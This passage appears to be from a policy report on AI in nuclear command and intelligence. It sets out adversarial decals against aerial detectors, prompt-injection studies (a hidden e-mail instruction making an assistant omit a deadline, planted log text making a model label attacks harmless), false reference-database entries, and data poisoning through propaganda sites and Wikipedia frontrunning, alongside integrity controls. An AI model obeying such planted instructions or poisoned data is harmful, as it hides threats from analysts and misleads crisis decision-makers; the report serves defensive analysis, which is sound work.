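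Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) obtained weaker results in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. In simulated images from almost directly overhead, their roof decal succeeded against 69% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres but fewer than 4% at 50 to 63 metres. They also photographed printed decals on two model cars from distances corresponding to these heights. All 21 attacks within the simulated range failed. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, so the result does not rule out the 12% that the simulation predicted.

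The two physical tests do not necessarily conflict, because one measured confidence and the other counted lost detections. They also used different detectors, and one used real cars while the other used model cars. Both suggest that digital results exaggerate what a printed pattern can do. Shrestha and colleagues found another sign of this in 24 simulated pictures. Decals designed separately for each picture all succeeded, but a single decal meant for all vehicles succeeded in 42% of the pictures.

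Distance matters because a camera averages away any detail smaller than the area a pixel covers. In the simulation, a pixel covered about 6 centimetres of ground, so a 2-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about 7 pixels wide, leaving little room for a pattern. An adversary could use a larger pattern, but people would notice it more easily.

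In NC3, this kind of attack would be more plausible against software that searches images for mobile missile launchers than against infrared launch detection. A distant launch looks like a point of light, with no visible surface to put a pattern on. An adversary would have to change the light's brightness or movement over time, and the imagery studies do not measure how well that would work. A printed pattern that confuses a camera would leave a radar image largely unaffected, so comparing the two images could expose the attack.

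### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an adversary places text in a document, and a language model wrongly follows it as an instruction. This can happen because language models have no built-in division between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text and predicts what should follow. Databases once had a similar weakness, but engineers could fix it by making the software keep commands and data apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind, and advises against using language models where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

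An adversary without access to a model can still manipulate it by getting text into something it will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. A hidden instruction in one e-mail made the assistant mark another, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final answer also gave no sign of it.

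Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues regard these figures as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, because the participants could see the conversation they were attacking. But an adversary may be able to try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. However, an adversary outside a closed system would not know which attempts had worked, and many failures might attract attention.

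*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, found a higher average success rate of 19.6%, as graded by a language model. A simpler automatic check put the rate at 15.4%. Newer models were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the attacker in 26.3% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. These rates depend heavily on the tasks and attacks the testers choose.

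The study closest to intelligence work concerns computer-security logs, which contain text written by intruders, such as attempted user names, just as intercepted messages contain text written by an adversary. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted misleading text in artificial records of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to classify or summarise them. Text that falsely claimed authority led the unprotected model to label 68% of the attacks as harmless.

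Summaries were even more vulnerable. One kind of planted text succeeded in 96% of cases without protection, in 38% when the model had to answer in a fixed format, and in 27% when a filter removed suspicious phrases. In the unprotected test, the summaries left the attack out, described it mildly or suggested that no action was necessary, but never explicitly labelled it as harmless. A program that looked only for false labels would therefore have missed almost every success.

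Pandey and Bhujang also compared the model with a simulated analyst based on earlier research. The simulation predicted that blunt orders to ignore previous instructions would make an unprotected classifier pass 92% of attacks as harmless, but the real model never followed them. Testers would therefore need to examine the model they intend to use, and repeat the tests when it changes.

Using a second language model to check the first may add little protection. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several families of models, so one planted text could cause a common-mode failure by misleading both models. Checking against the original documents is better, but people use summaries because they lack time to read the originals.

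### False entries in reference databases

In addition to live data, a warning or intelligence model may use stored records, such as notices of planned launches, the heat signatures of known missiles, and the usual positions of a rival's submarines. An adversary who changed these records could alter the model's conclusion without tampering with a sensor. A false notice of a satellite launch could make a real attack look harmless. Deleting a genuine notice could make a harmless launch look like an attack, as happened by accident in 1995, when Norway's launch notice apparently did not reach Russian radar operators.

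A false entry differs from prompt injection because it need not contain an instruction. A filter that searches for commands would miss an entry that reads like an ordinary statement of fact. The model might cite the entry correctly, which would make its answer more convincing. An operator could check the entry against an older copy or with the office that supplied it, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

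The adversary would need permission to edit the database or influence over one of its sources. Influencing a source is easier when the database draws on commercial data, public registers or news reports. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) argues that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting those data a possible military strategy. The security-log experiment comes closest to measuring this kind of attack because its text was planted in stored records, but it tested misleading instructions more than false facts.

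### How feasible such attacks are

Isolation gives NC3 real protection. Most of the experiments gave the attacker advantages that an outsider would lack, such as a copy of the model, a view of the conversation or the ability to write directly into the data stream. An adversary facing a closed system would have to obtain these through spies, insiders or suppliers, and might have only one chance to attack. Encrypted links and varied sensors make an attack harder still.

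Keeping a model secret does not fully protect it, because inputs designed to fool one model can also fool another. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals using two models and tested them in simulation on others. The largest effect, about 60 percentage points greater than that of a plain decal of the same size, was on a model they had not used in the design, although most of the others were much less affected.

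Isolating a warning system from other networks does not fully protect it, because the system must still take in light, radar echoes and reports from outside, and all of these can mislead it. Blakely and colleagues add that attackers can compromise isolated networks by exploiting legitimate access. They cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and went undetected for long periods before it was exposed in 2010.

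The barriers to manipulating inputs fall as more systems share data, as those that feed Pathfinder already do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* reports that General Cotton told a conference in 2024 that AI could help fuse nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data-sharing with allies. Officers can check a warning against each newly connected source, but an adversary could also use the connection to get into the shared systems.

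The same memo warns that prompt injection and adversarial examples could distort early-warning analysis once AI is in use, but it offers no measurements. Prompt injection is the less plausible of the two threats because it affects only language models, and no public document describes one in the missile-warning system. Prompt injection is a more immediate concern for the intelligence summaries that leaders read in a slower crisis.

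None of the studies and reports discussed here describes a successful attack of this kind on NC3. That is weak evidence of safety, because a government would probably keep such an attack secret, and a well-made one might look like a sensor fault or an ordinary mistake.

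## How AI-processed intelligence reaches nuclear decision-makers

Much of what a leader reads in a nuclear crisis comes from outside NC3. Warning sensors can detect a missile launch, but they reveal little about whether a rival is preparing one, or why. For that, leaders depend on intelligence assessments, which draw on news reports, social media, commercial satellite images, intercepted messages and the systems that conventional forces use to find targets.

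AI already processes some of this material. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Maven Smart System, which Northern Command is moving to, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. As more staffs share one platform, a summary written for a conventional commander becomes easier for a nuclear planner to find and reuse.

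No public document shows an AI-written passage being used in an assessment for a President, so the route described here is an inference from how the separate parts work.

### One false report, two confirmations

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and an anonymous account posts an AI-generated picture of one side's mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The launchers have not moved. The table shows the claim as it passes through four documents.

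| Document | Wording | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| A local news site's article about the post | "Unconfirmed reports say launchers have left the base" | The anonymous account |
| A language model's news summary for a conventional command | "Local media report launchers leaving the base" | The word "unconfirmed" |
| A second agency's report, which cites the summary | "Military reporting indicates that launchers have dispersed" | The news site |
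| A crisis briefing that another model drafts from the summary and the report | "Two sources confirm that launchers have dispersed" | The link between the two sources |

Only the person who posted the picture intended to deceive anyone. Each document reached its next reader unaltered, so every document would pass an integrity check. Like a duplicate radar track, the second agency's report adds no evidence, but the repetition is harder to spot because the wording has changed.

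Other systems could then reinforce the mistake. A conventional targeting system might prioritize the roads around the base, so that more sensors watch them and report more vehicles. A commercial satellite image might show closed shelters, and an analyst who already expects a dispersal could record it as consistent with one, although the shelters would look the same if the launchers had never left.

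Caveats are easily lost when intelligence is rewritten several times. If each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping the word "unconfirmed", the word would remain after four rewrites only 66% of the time.

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. In 2005, a presidential commission found that nearly all US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one defector, who had invented it. AI increases the number of rewrites and spreads them faster. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) points out that the user may never see the original manipulation, only the output of a tool that has "already absorbed compromised material".

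### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan argued in September 2025 that AI in and around NC3 may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their decisions. He said the international focus on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches overshadows this problem, which is less understood.

One danger is cascading errors, in which a flawed or manipulated model passes its mistake to other systems. A small error can have disproportionate effects once several models feed one another. Shanahan also expects emergent behaviour, meaning unprogrammed outcomes that arise when models interact. Cascading errors are the more plausible danger today because the launcher case requires only ordinary summarising. Shanahan writes that there is no evidence of any true self-learning systems in military use.

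Another risk comes from AI in adjacent systems, such as surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and decision-support software. Nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, and nobody will have time to investigate during a crisis. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to start studying these influences in detail now, from the most likely to the most dangerous.

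He considered large language models a more immediate and underestimated risk, even though they seem distant from nuclear operations. Federal agencies were already piloting them, and he judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Text that a model writes for another purpose can later enter nuclear planning without attribution.

His last concern is AI agents, which can act across systems and networks with little supervision. He notes that enforcing limits on an agent is much harder than directing it towards a task. In the launcher case, a single agent could find the article, file a summary and later cite that summary as if it were a separate source.

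Shanahan offers no measurements and no documented case of AI distorting a nuclear assessment. His judgement that language models are brittle is probably the most dated of his objections, because the models have improved considerably since he wrote. His objection about opacity is less dated, since a better-written summary still does not show which source supports each sentence. He does not oppose military AI in general. He sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design and safety, and acknowledges that it could improve early warning.

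He proposes that US leaders should, at a minimum, require explicit disclosure of any use of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This would take few resources and would not prevent anyone from using the tools. But in the launcher case, the second agency's analyst may not know that a model wrote the summary, so disclosure would work only if every later document that used the text also carried the label. A yes-or-no label would also lose its value if analysts routinely used AI for translation or editing, because it would then appear on almost everything.

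### Data corruption as a military strategy

An adversary could try to start such a chain deliberately, as part of the data corruption strategy that Bresnick and Probasco described in November 2026. They note that the US military has used Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support military decisions. As a military relies more on a model's analysis of events, its opponents gain more from altering the model's input data.

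Spoofing is older than machine learning. During the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the system as "easily spoofed" by the enemy on the ground.

Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) recommends that the United States covertly poison the data of adversaries' AI systems. Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* argues that the laws of war can deal with data poisoning once fighting has begun, but that poisoning in peacetime is the harder legal problem. An attacker who wanted to influence an assessment in a crisis might well have to begin poisoning the data in peacetime.

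A nuclear power that corrupts a rival's data to hide its own forces creates a risk that neither side could easily control. If it is not about to attack, it wants the rival to know this. But the rival may conclude from the corrupted data that an attack is coming, or may stop trusting its own data and assume the worst.

### What language models repeat from polluted sources

Most of the public evidence on polluted sources concerns state propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of items with the help of AI, almost certainly to influence language models. Common Crawl is a public web archive that supplies training text to many developers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up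 from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release covers about 2 billion pages, so the network's share is tiny overall, but it could be much larger on a narrow subject.

DFRLab also gave an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a known article and let it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. It did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The test could not show whether models have learned Pravda articles, because most of these are newer than the model. It also does not show that a model that completes a propaganda article from its first sentence would repeat the claim in answer to an analyst's question.

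The Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026) cites the audit in arguing that adversaries are poisoning the models on which defence analysts rely. That goes beyond the evidence, since DFRLab did not test any model in defence use. The article's stronger point is that deepfake-detection software cannot catch a model whose training data have skewed its answers.

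*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) reports more reassuring results from a test in which researchers asked four popular chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a site in the Pravda network. The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. The researchers criticised that figure because NewsGuard had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

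They attribute the Pravda citations mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details. Ordinary users seldom ask such questions, but a crisis analyst may ask mostly about such details, for example which unit left which base last night. In the first hours of a crisis, reliable reporting will often be missing, and an adversary can fill the gap. A Lawfare article describes how AI systems that summarise the web can reinforce a falsehood once enough fringe outlets have repeated it.

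Openly published state media can also influence models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained an older open model on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. When nine people compared commercial models' answers without knowing the original language, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of cases. An analyst who asked about Beijing's intentions in Chinese might therefore get a different impression from one who asked in English. However, the study measured how favourable the answers were, and favourable answers can still be accurate.

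Documents that a model retrieves while answering can have a similar effect. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models from 2024 which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When the models were given state media before answering, their agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy, fell in 8 of 16 set-ups and rose in only 2. Giving a model media from every country claiming a territory made its answers more consistent across languages than giving it media from only one country, but also produced the lowest accuracy. An analyst who repeated a question in several languages and treated matching answers as confirmation could have been misled.

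### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

A deepfake is a realistic picture, video or recording made or altered with AI. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) gives examples from the Iran conflict, including fake videos of a strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. In August 2026, STRATCOM commander Admiral Richard Correll warned that states are experimenting with deepfakes to influence government decisions as well as public opinion, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*.

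A fake video of a foreign leader's statement is unlikely to cause a nuclear decision on its own, because a nuclear-armed government has better ways to check the statement. It can call the other government, consult its embassy and compare the statement with the movements of forces. The video is more dangerous as one item among many, particularly if a model has turned it into a line of text and the reader cannot see the footage.

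Deepfakes also weaken genuine evidence. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. Suppose analysts think there is a 1% chance that a rival leader has ordered missile forces onto alert, and then a video of the order appears. A real order would produce such a video 90% of the time. If the chance of a fake video appearing without a real order is 1 in 1,000, the video raises the probability of a real order to about 90%. If fakes become common and that chance rises to 1 in 10, the same video raises the probability to only about 8%.

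The loss of trust could be worst when a genuine message is meant to reassure. If a government fires a missile by accident and its leader appears on video to say so, the other side may suspect a trick. An adversary that had already circulated many fakes would not need a convincing fake of this message to create that suspicion.

Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) extend the term to data poisoning in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology. They warn that poisoned data could lead to unintended escalation or paralysis. A government may distrust all of its data if it knows that some are false but not which ones.

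### Does a human in the loop catch bad data?

The usual safeguard against bad AI output is human review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken this safeguard. It can lead people to miss an event because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had university students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The students were civilians with little training, and a mistake had no serious consequences for them.

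In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, and then offered some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

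Players in Wehsener and colleagues' table-top exercise trusted human sources more than machine ones and discounted the output of AI tools. The exercise had a nuclear setting, but it was not a controlled experiment on automation bias, and its results may reflect how unfamiliar the tools were in early 2023. None of these three studies tested serving nuclear-warning officers with a system they used every day. Together they suggest that trust depends on experience and on the task, so a government can't assume that its officers will trust a system too much or too little.

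In the launcher case, even a sceptical reader would struggle to spot the error, because the briefing refers to two sources without indicating that they are the same. The reader also has nothing like the direct sensor feeds that exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Three officers who read the same summary provide little more protection than one, because a human in the loop can correct bad data only with some information that has not passed through the same process, enough time to use it, and the authority to delay the result.

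Time is often the main limit on how many summaries an analyst can check. If an analyst receives 200 in a shift and needs ten minutes to check each against its sources, checking them all would take over 33 hours. The analyst has to choose which to check, and is unlikely to pick a false one that fits expectations.

Several recent publications question whether formal human control is enough when decision-makers rely on AI. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, writes that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which options appear feasible, even where commanders keep their formal authority. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns of unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems.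 Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) questions what meaningful control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. Requiring that humans make decisions about nuclear weapons does not ensure that the information they rely on is accurate.

### AI as a check on deception and overload

AI could also make the launcher error less likely. A model could compare thousands of reports, detect that two share an unusual detail or the same picture, and trace both to one post. Analysts can do this too, but rarely for every report. Without such help, they leave some material unread when there is too much of it, as NORAD once did with its radar data.

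Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how well software can recognise propaganda. Trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a recurring Russian narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the results that supported one, because such narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. This weakens DFRLab's suggestion that developers can deal with polluted search results by blocking propaganda domains.

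The best language model did much better, with an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged documents that really are propaganda, with recall R, the share of all propaganda that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.73 would mean that 27% of the flagged documents were not propaganda and that the model missed 27% of the propaganda. That is accurate enough to help an analyst decide what to examine, but not accurate enough to delete documents automatically. Smaller models often mistook documents that discussed a narrative for documents that supported it, so they might also flag articles that expose a false story.

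In the chatbot study, two thirds of the answers that cited a Pravda site either warned that its claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation. But about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gave a false claim more credibility than it deserved.

On this evidence, AI is more useful for finding reasons to doubt an assessment than for certifying that it is true. If a model wrongly flags a sound report, an analyst loses some time, but if it wrongly certifies a false one, the error may reach the President. The checking model should also work from the original documents, because a model that reads only the finished briefing could not detect that the briefing's two sources were the same.

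### What a briefing could show

A briefing can give its readers some of the information that summarising removes. The table applies this to the launcher case, with invented details.

| Item | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Two sources" | "One anonymous post, repeated in two reports" |
| Age | "Reported today" | "Posted 31 hours ago; date of picture unknown" |
| Confidence | "Moderate" | "Low, because nobody has verified the picture and satellite images fit either account" |
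| Dissent | "None" | "Imagery analysts see no fresh vehicle tracks outside the base" |
| Model's role | "AI-assisted" | "A model wrote this paragraph from documents 4 and 7; no analyst has read document 4" |

The source entry would help most here because it counts independent origins instead of reports. The age entry matters because each rewrite gives old information a new date. The confidence rating needs a stated reason because, without one, readers cannot tell whether "moderate" describes the quality of the source or the chance that the launchers have moved.

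A model told to include opposing views might present propaganda as a respectable alternative, as some chatbots did with Pravda. Recording disagreement among named groups of analysts, together with their evidence, is safer.

The last entry extends Shanahan's disclosure proposal by recording what the model did and what people checked. The model should not be the only source of this information. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers. The surrounding software can record which documents the model received, but an analyst still has to confirm that those documents support the text.

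A President with minutes to decide will not read five entries for every sentence. Staff could keep the full record and put only the most important warning at the top, such as "all reports of launcher movement come from one unverified post". In a slower crisis, advisers would have time to examine the rest.

However, source labels may not change what readers do, and people may stop noticing them. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph on trust in military AI, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging the whole system of people, data, models and institutions by whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty. An exercise could apply that standard by giving two groups of crisis staff the same assessment, including a planted false report, and labelling the sources for only one group. The organisers would count how many people in each group found the false report and how many wrongly rejected a true one.

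## Technical controls that keep data intact and traceable

The source entries in such a briefing depend on records that computers and analysts kept at every earlier stage. Most of the controls that protect those records come from general computer security and are older than modern AI. How NC3 uses them is classified, so the traced record below illustrates what engineers could build.

### Codes, hashes and signatures

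An error-detecting code catches accidental damage to a message. The simplest, a parity bit, records whether the message contains an odd or an even number of 1s. It detects a single flipped bit but misses two, because the second flip restores the original parity. The cyclic redundancy check that NORAD adopted after the 1980 alerts is much stronger. A 32-bit version misses only about 1 in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. A cyclic redundancy check does not protect against deliberate tampering, because an adversary can change the message and calculate a new check value to match.

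A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from data of any length, using a method that makes it impractical to find other data with the same value. To check that data hasn't changed, the receiver hashes it and compares the result with a hash from the source. An adversary who can replace both the data and the source's hash can make them match. The comparison also misses anything that happened to the data before the source published it, as the guidance *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* points out. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued this guidance jointly with agencies from seven other countries.

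A digital signature also identifies the sender, who has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may hold. For a message m with hash H(m), the sender calculates

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and the receiver uses the public key to check that s fits H(m). A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show that the key is still in the right hands or that the message is true. An adversary could also resend a signed message from last week, so the signed part has to include the time and a sequence number.

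Two computers that share a secret key can use a message authentication code instead of a digital signature. The code is shorter and faster to check. But because both computers hold the same key, a third party cannot tell from the code which of them wrote the message.

### Provenance records and append-only logs

A useful provenance record contains the hashes of the inputs, the version of the software that processed them, and the name of anyone who changed them. Software can use the hashes to trace an output back to the original readings. But a compromised computer can write a false history for its own output. A complete record can also accompany a false statement, because provenance describes only where something came from.

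NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends keeping provenance in a signed, append-only log, to which people can add entries but whose old entries they cannot change. One common design links the entries with hashes:

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, entry n)

Each value L depends on the one before it. If somebody alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, all the values from L₅₀₀ onwards will be wrong. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them in moments, so another organisation has to keep a recent value for comparison. These checks cannot detect events that nobody entered or entries that were false from the start.

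### Rules about who may change what

Access rules can stop doubtful data from altering trusted data. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, of the US research organisation MITRE, proposed giving every program and file an integrity level. Under his strict rule, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write to data more trusted than itself. For example, a program that calculates missile tracks could not read social media posts, and a program that reads those posts could not change a track.

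Sensor fusion and intelligence analysis fit this rule badly because their purpose is to combine sources of different quality. A looser version lets a program read anything but lowers its output to the trust level of its least trusted input. One news article among a thousand sensor readings would then lower the whole assessment to the article's level. If staff then routinely raised the level by hand, the rule would protect very little.

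David Clark and David Wilson proposed a more practical model in 1987, based on commercial bookkeeping. People can change important data only through approved procedures, which check new input before accepting it and log each change. Other procedures confirm that the data remain consistent. The person who approves a procedure may not also run it. In a warning centre, one engineer might propose a lower brightness threshold and a second might approve it. The two engineers could still collude, and a threshold that passes every consistency check can still be a bad choice.

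The Clark–Wilson model also requires somebody to certify that each procedure leaves the data in a valid state. That is feasible for a program that adds two columns of figures but much harder for a trained model, because testers can't try every input or tell from the parameters what the model will do. It is safer to treat a model's output as new, unverified input that must pass a separate check before it can change a trusted record.

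Both models could limit the damage from prompt injection without having to detect it. After an AI agent reads an outside document, it could lose permission to edit the reference database until a person reviews its proposed change. A hidden instruction in the document might still distort the agent's summary, but it could not delete a launch notice from the database.

### Gateways, zero trust and test systems

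A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to make data flow in only one direction. A typical one has a light transmitter on one side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. This strongly protects a warning centre that uses a diode to send data to a less secure network.

A one-way gateway pointing into the centre protects integrity much less. It can stop secrets from leaking out, but it lets in false reports as easily as true ones. Because the receiver can't ask for a lost message again, the sender has to repeat messages or add codes that let the receiver repair errors. Much NC3 traffic also has to flow both ways, as when officers question a report or confirm that an order has arrived.

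Under zero trust, being inside a network does not by itself give a user access to anything. For each request, software checks who is asking, whether the device is in good condition and whether that user may have those data. An intruder who takes over a maintenance computer therefore cannot automatically reach the track database. But an authorised officer who has made a mistake or taken a bribe would pass all the checks. *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, the NSA's list of its publications, shows how established the approach has become. In October 2026 the NSA added guidance on using zero trust in the Pentagon's critical operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

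Test systems need their own computers and lines, as the false attack of November 1979 showed. They should also have their own signing keys. If a simulator holds only a test key, live computers will reject its messages even when somebody connects the wrong cable. This safeguard would not have helped with a ground station that signed live and simulated data with the same key and relied on a switch to mark the simulated data.

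### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document does not discuss nuclear weapons, but its intended readers include the owners of "national security systems", the US government's term for its most sensitive military and intelligence computers.

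The guidance lists ten practices, several of which are already described above: tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing each revision of a data set, using zero trust and restricting access. The others include encryption, secure storage and deletion, methods that protect privacy, and regular risk assessments. The guidance then examines three areas of risk.

| Risk area | What can go wrong | Main recommendations |
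|---|---|---|
| Data supply chain | A developer takes in data that an outsider has altered, or a model trained on such data | Check and sign data on arrival; compare hashes at download; ask suppliers to certify their data |
| Maliciously modified data | Somebody inserts poisoned records, false information or misleading descriptions of the data | Screen for anomalies; secure the training process; compare the answers of several models |
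| Data drift | Live data come to differ from the training data | Monitor inputs and outputs; test data quality; retrain on current data |

One of the most useful recommendations is to verify the training database before each training run, and to stop and audit the database if the check fails. Another is to store each edited record as a new entry so that the original remains available.

Hashes can detect one of two common ways to poison public data sets. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired web address that a data set still lists and changes the content there. A hash from the original compiler exposes the change. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy. According to the NSA, this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. A hash does not help here, because the false text is already present when the compiler calculates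 the hash. Both attacks matter more for language models that summarise intelligence than for classifiers trained on closed sensor archives.

Some of the advice is weak for nuclear warning. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues found five months later that extra clean data barely reduced the poison's effect. For data collected from the web, the guidance recommends trusting an item more if it appears on many sites. That helps against an attacker who controls one site, but not against an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes the same claims on many.

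The guidance also gives a rule of thumb that slow changes are probably drift and abrupt ones are probably an attack. An adversary who knows the rule can change the data slowly, as in the trust-decay attack in the Argonne tests.

The guidance is still in its first version. The NSA's list dated it May 2025 when checked in March 2026, and none of the agency's additions from late July to November was a new edition. In December 2025 the agency and its partners published related principles for using AI in operational technology, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. In March 2026 Australia and seven other countries revised the AI supply chain guidance that NCSC-NZ co-published. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarizes the changes, which include new advice on quarantining and testing outside data and on testing whether models perform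 as expected.

Quarantine means keeping new data on an isolated computer until automated tests have checked it for malicious content and signs of poisoning. NCSC-NZ also advises developers to prefer real data to generated data, or at least to give real data more weight. Developers cannot follow this advice for nuclear attacks, but they could follow it for the ordinary background that a warning model must learn to ignore.

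### One detection from sensor to display

In the earlier example, a satellite records a bright infrared point over a desert at 03:12. The table shows how engineers could protect that record on its way to a command centre.

| Stage | What the computer signs | What it logs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | The reading, time, sensor number, software version and sequence number 48,211 | A copy in its own memory | The sensor's temperature and voltage with their normal ranges |
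| Ground station | A receipt with the record's hash and arrival time | The original record and the receipt | The signature with the satellite's public key; the sequence number with the previous one |
| Tracking software | The track, with hashes of the readings behind it | The track and any readings it rejected | Both earlier signatures; the new position with the predicted one |
| Assessment centre | The assessment, with hashes of the satellite and radar tracks | The assessment and the officers' decisions | The satellite track with the radar track |
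| Display | A copy of what appeared on the screen | The same copy | The number of missiles on the screen with the number in the signed assessment |

Suppose a satellite detects a launch with a brightness of 410, above the alert threshold of 100. An intruder on the line from the ground station changes 410 to 41 to hide the launch. This changes the record's hash, so the satellite's signature no longer matches. The tracking software rejects the record and fetches the original from the ground station's log. If the intruder deletes the record instead, record 48,212 arrives without 48,211, and the gap in the numbering shows that a record is missing.

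A more capable intruder might take over the tracking computer and use its key to sign a false track, so that all the signatures would be valid. A second computer could still expose the fraud by recalculating the track from the satellite's signed readings, but only if the system had kept those readings and passed them on. The final comparison, between the screen and the assessment, would catch a fault like the stray 2s of 1980.

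Now suppose nobody interferes, and the bright point is sunlight on a high cloud. The satellite measures 410 and signs the reading, and the assessment reports a possible launch. Every signature is valid, the sequence is complete and the display matches the assessment, so only the later radar comparison can cast doubt on the reported launch.

The valid signatures rule out some explanations for the number 410, but not sunlight. In the earlier illustration, a single alarm implied a 0.01% chance of a real attack, and signing the alarm would barely change that. But a display might mark the record "verified", and an officer with little time might take this to mean that a missile exists. "Unaltered since the satellite" would be a safer label.

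### Controls for accuracy

Calibration compares a sensor's reading with a known value. If a star with a known brightness of 200 units reads as 180, and dark sky reads as 0, the software multiplies later readings by 200/180, or about 1.11. A raw reading of 95 then becomes about 106 and crosses an alert threshold of 100. Calibration files need their own signatures and logs because one wrong calibration value could alter every later result while leaving the raw readings intact.

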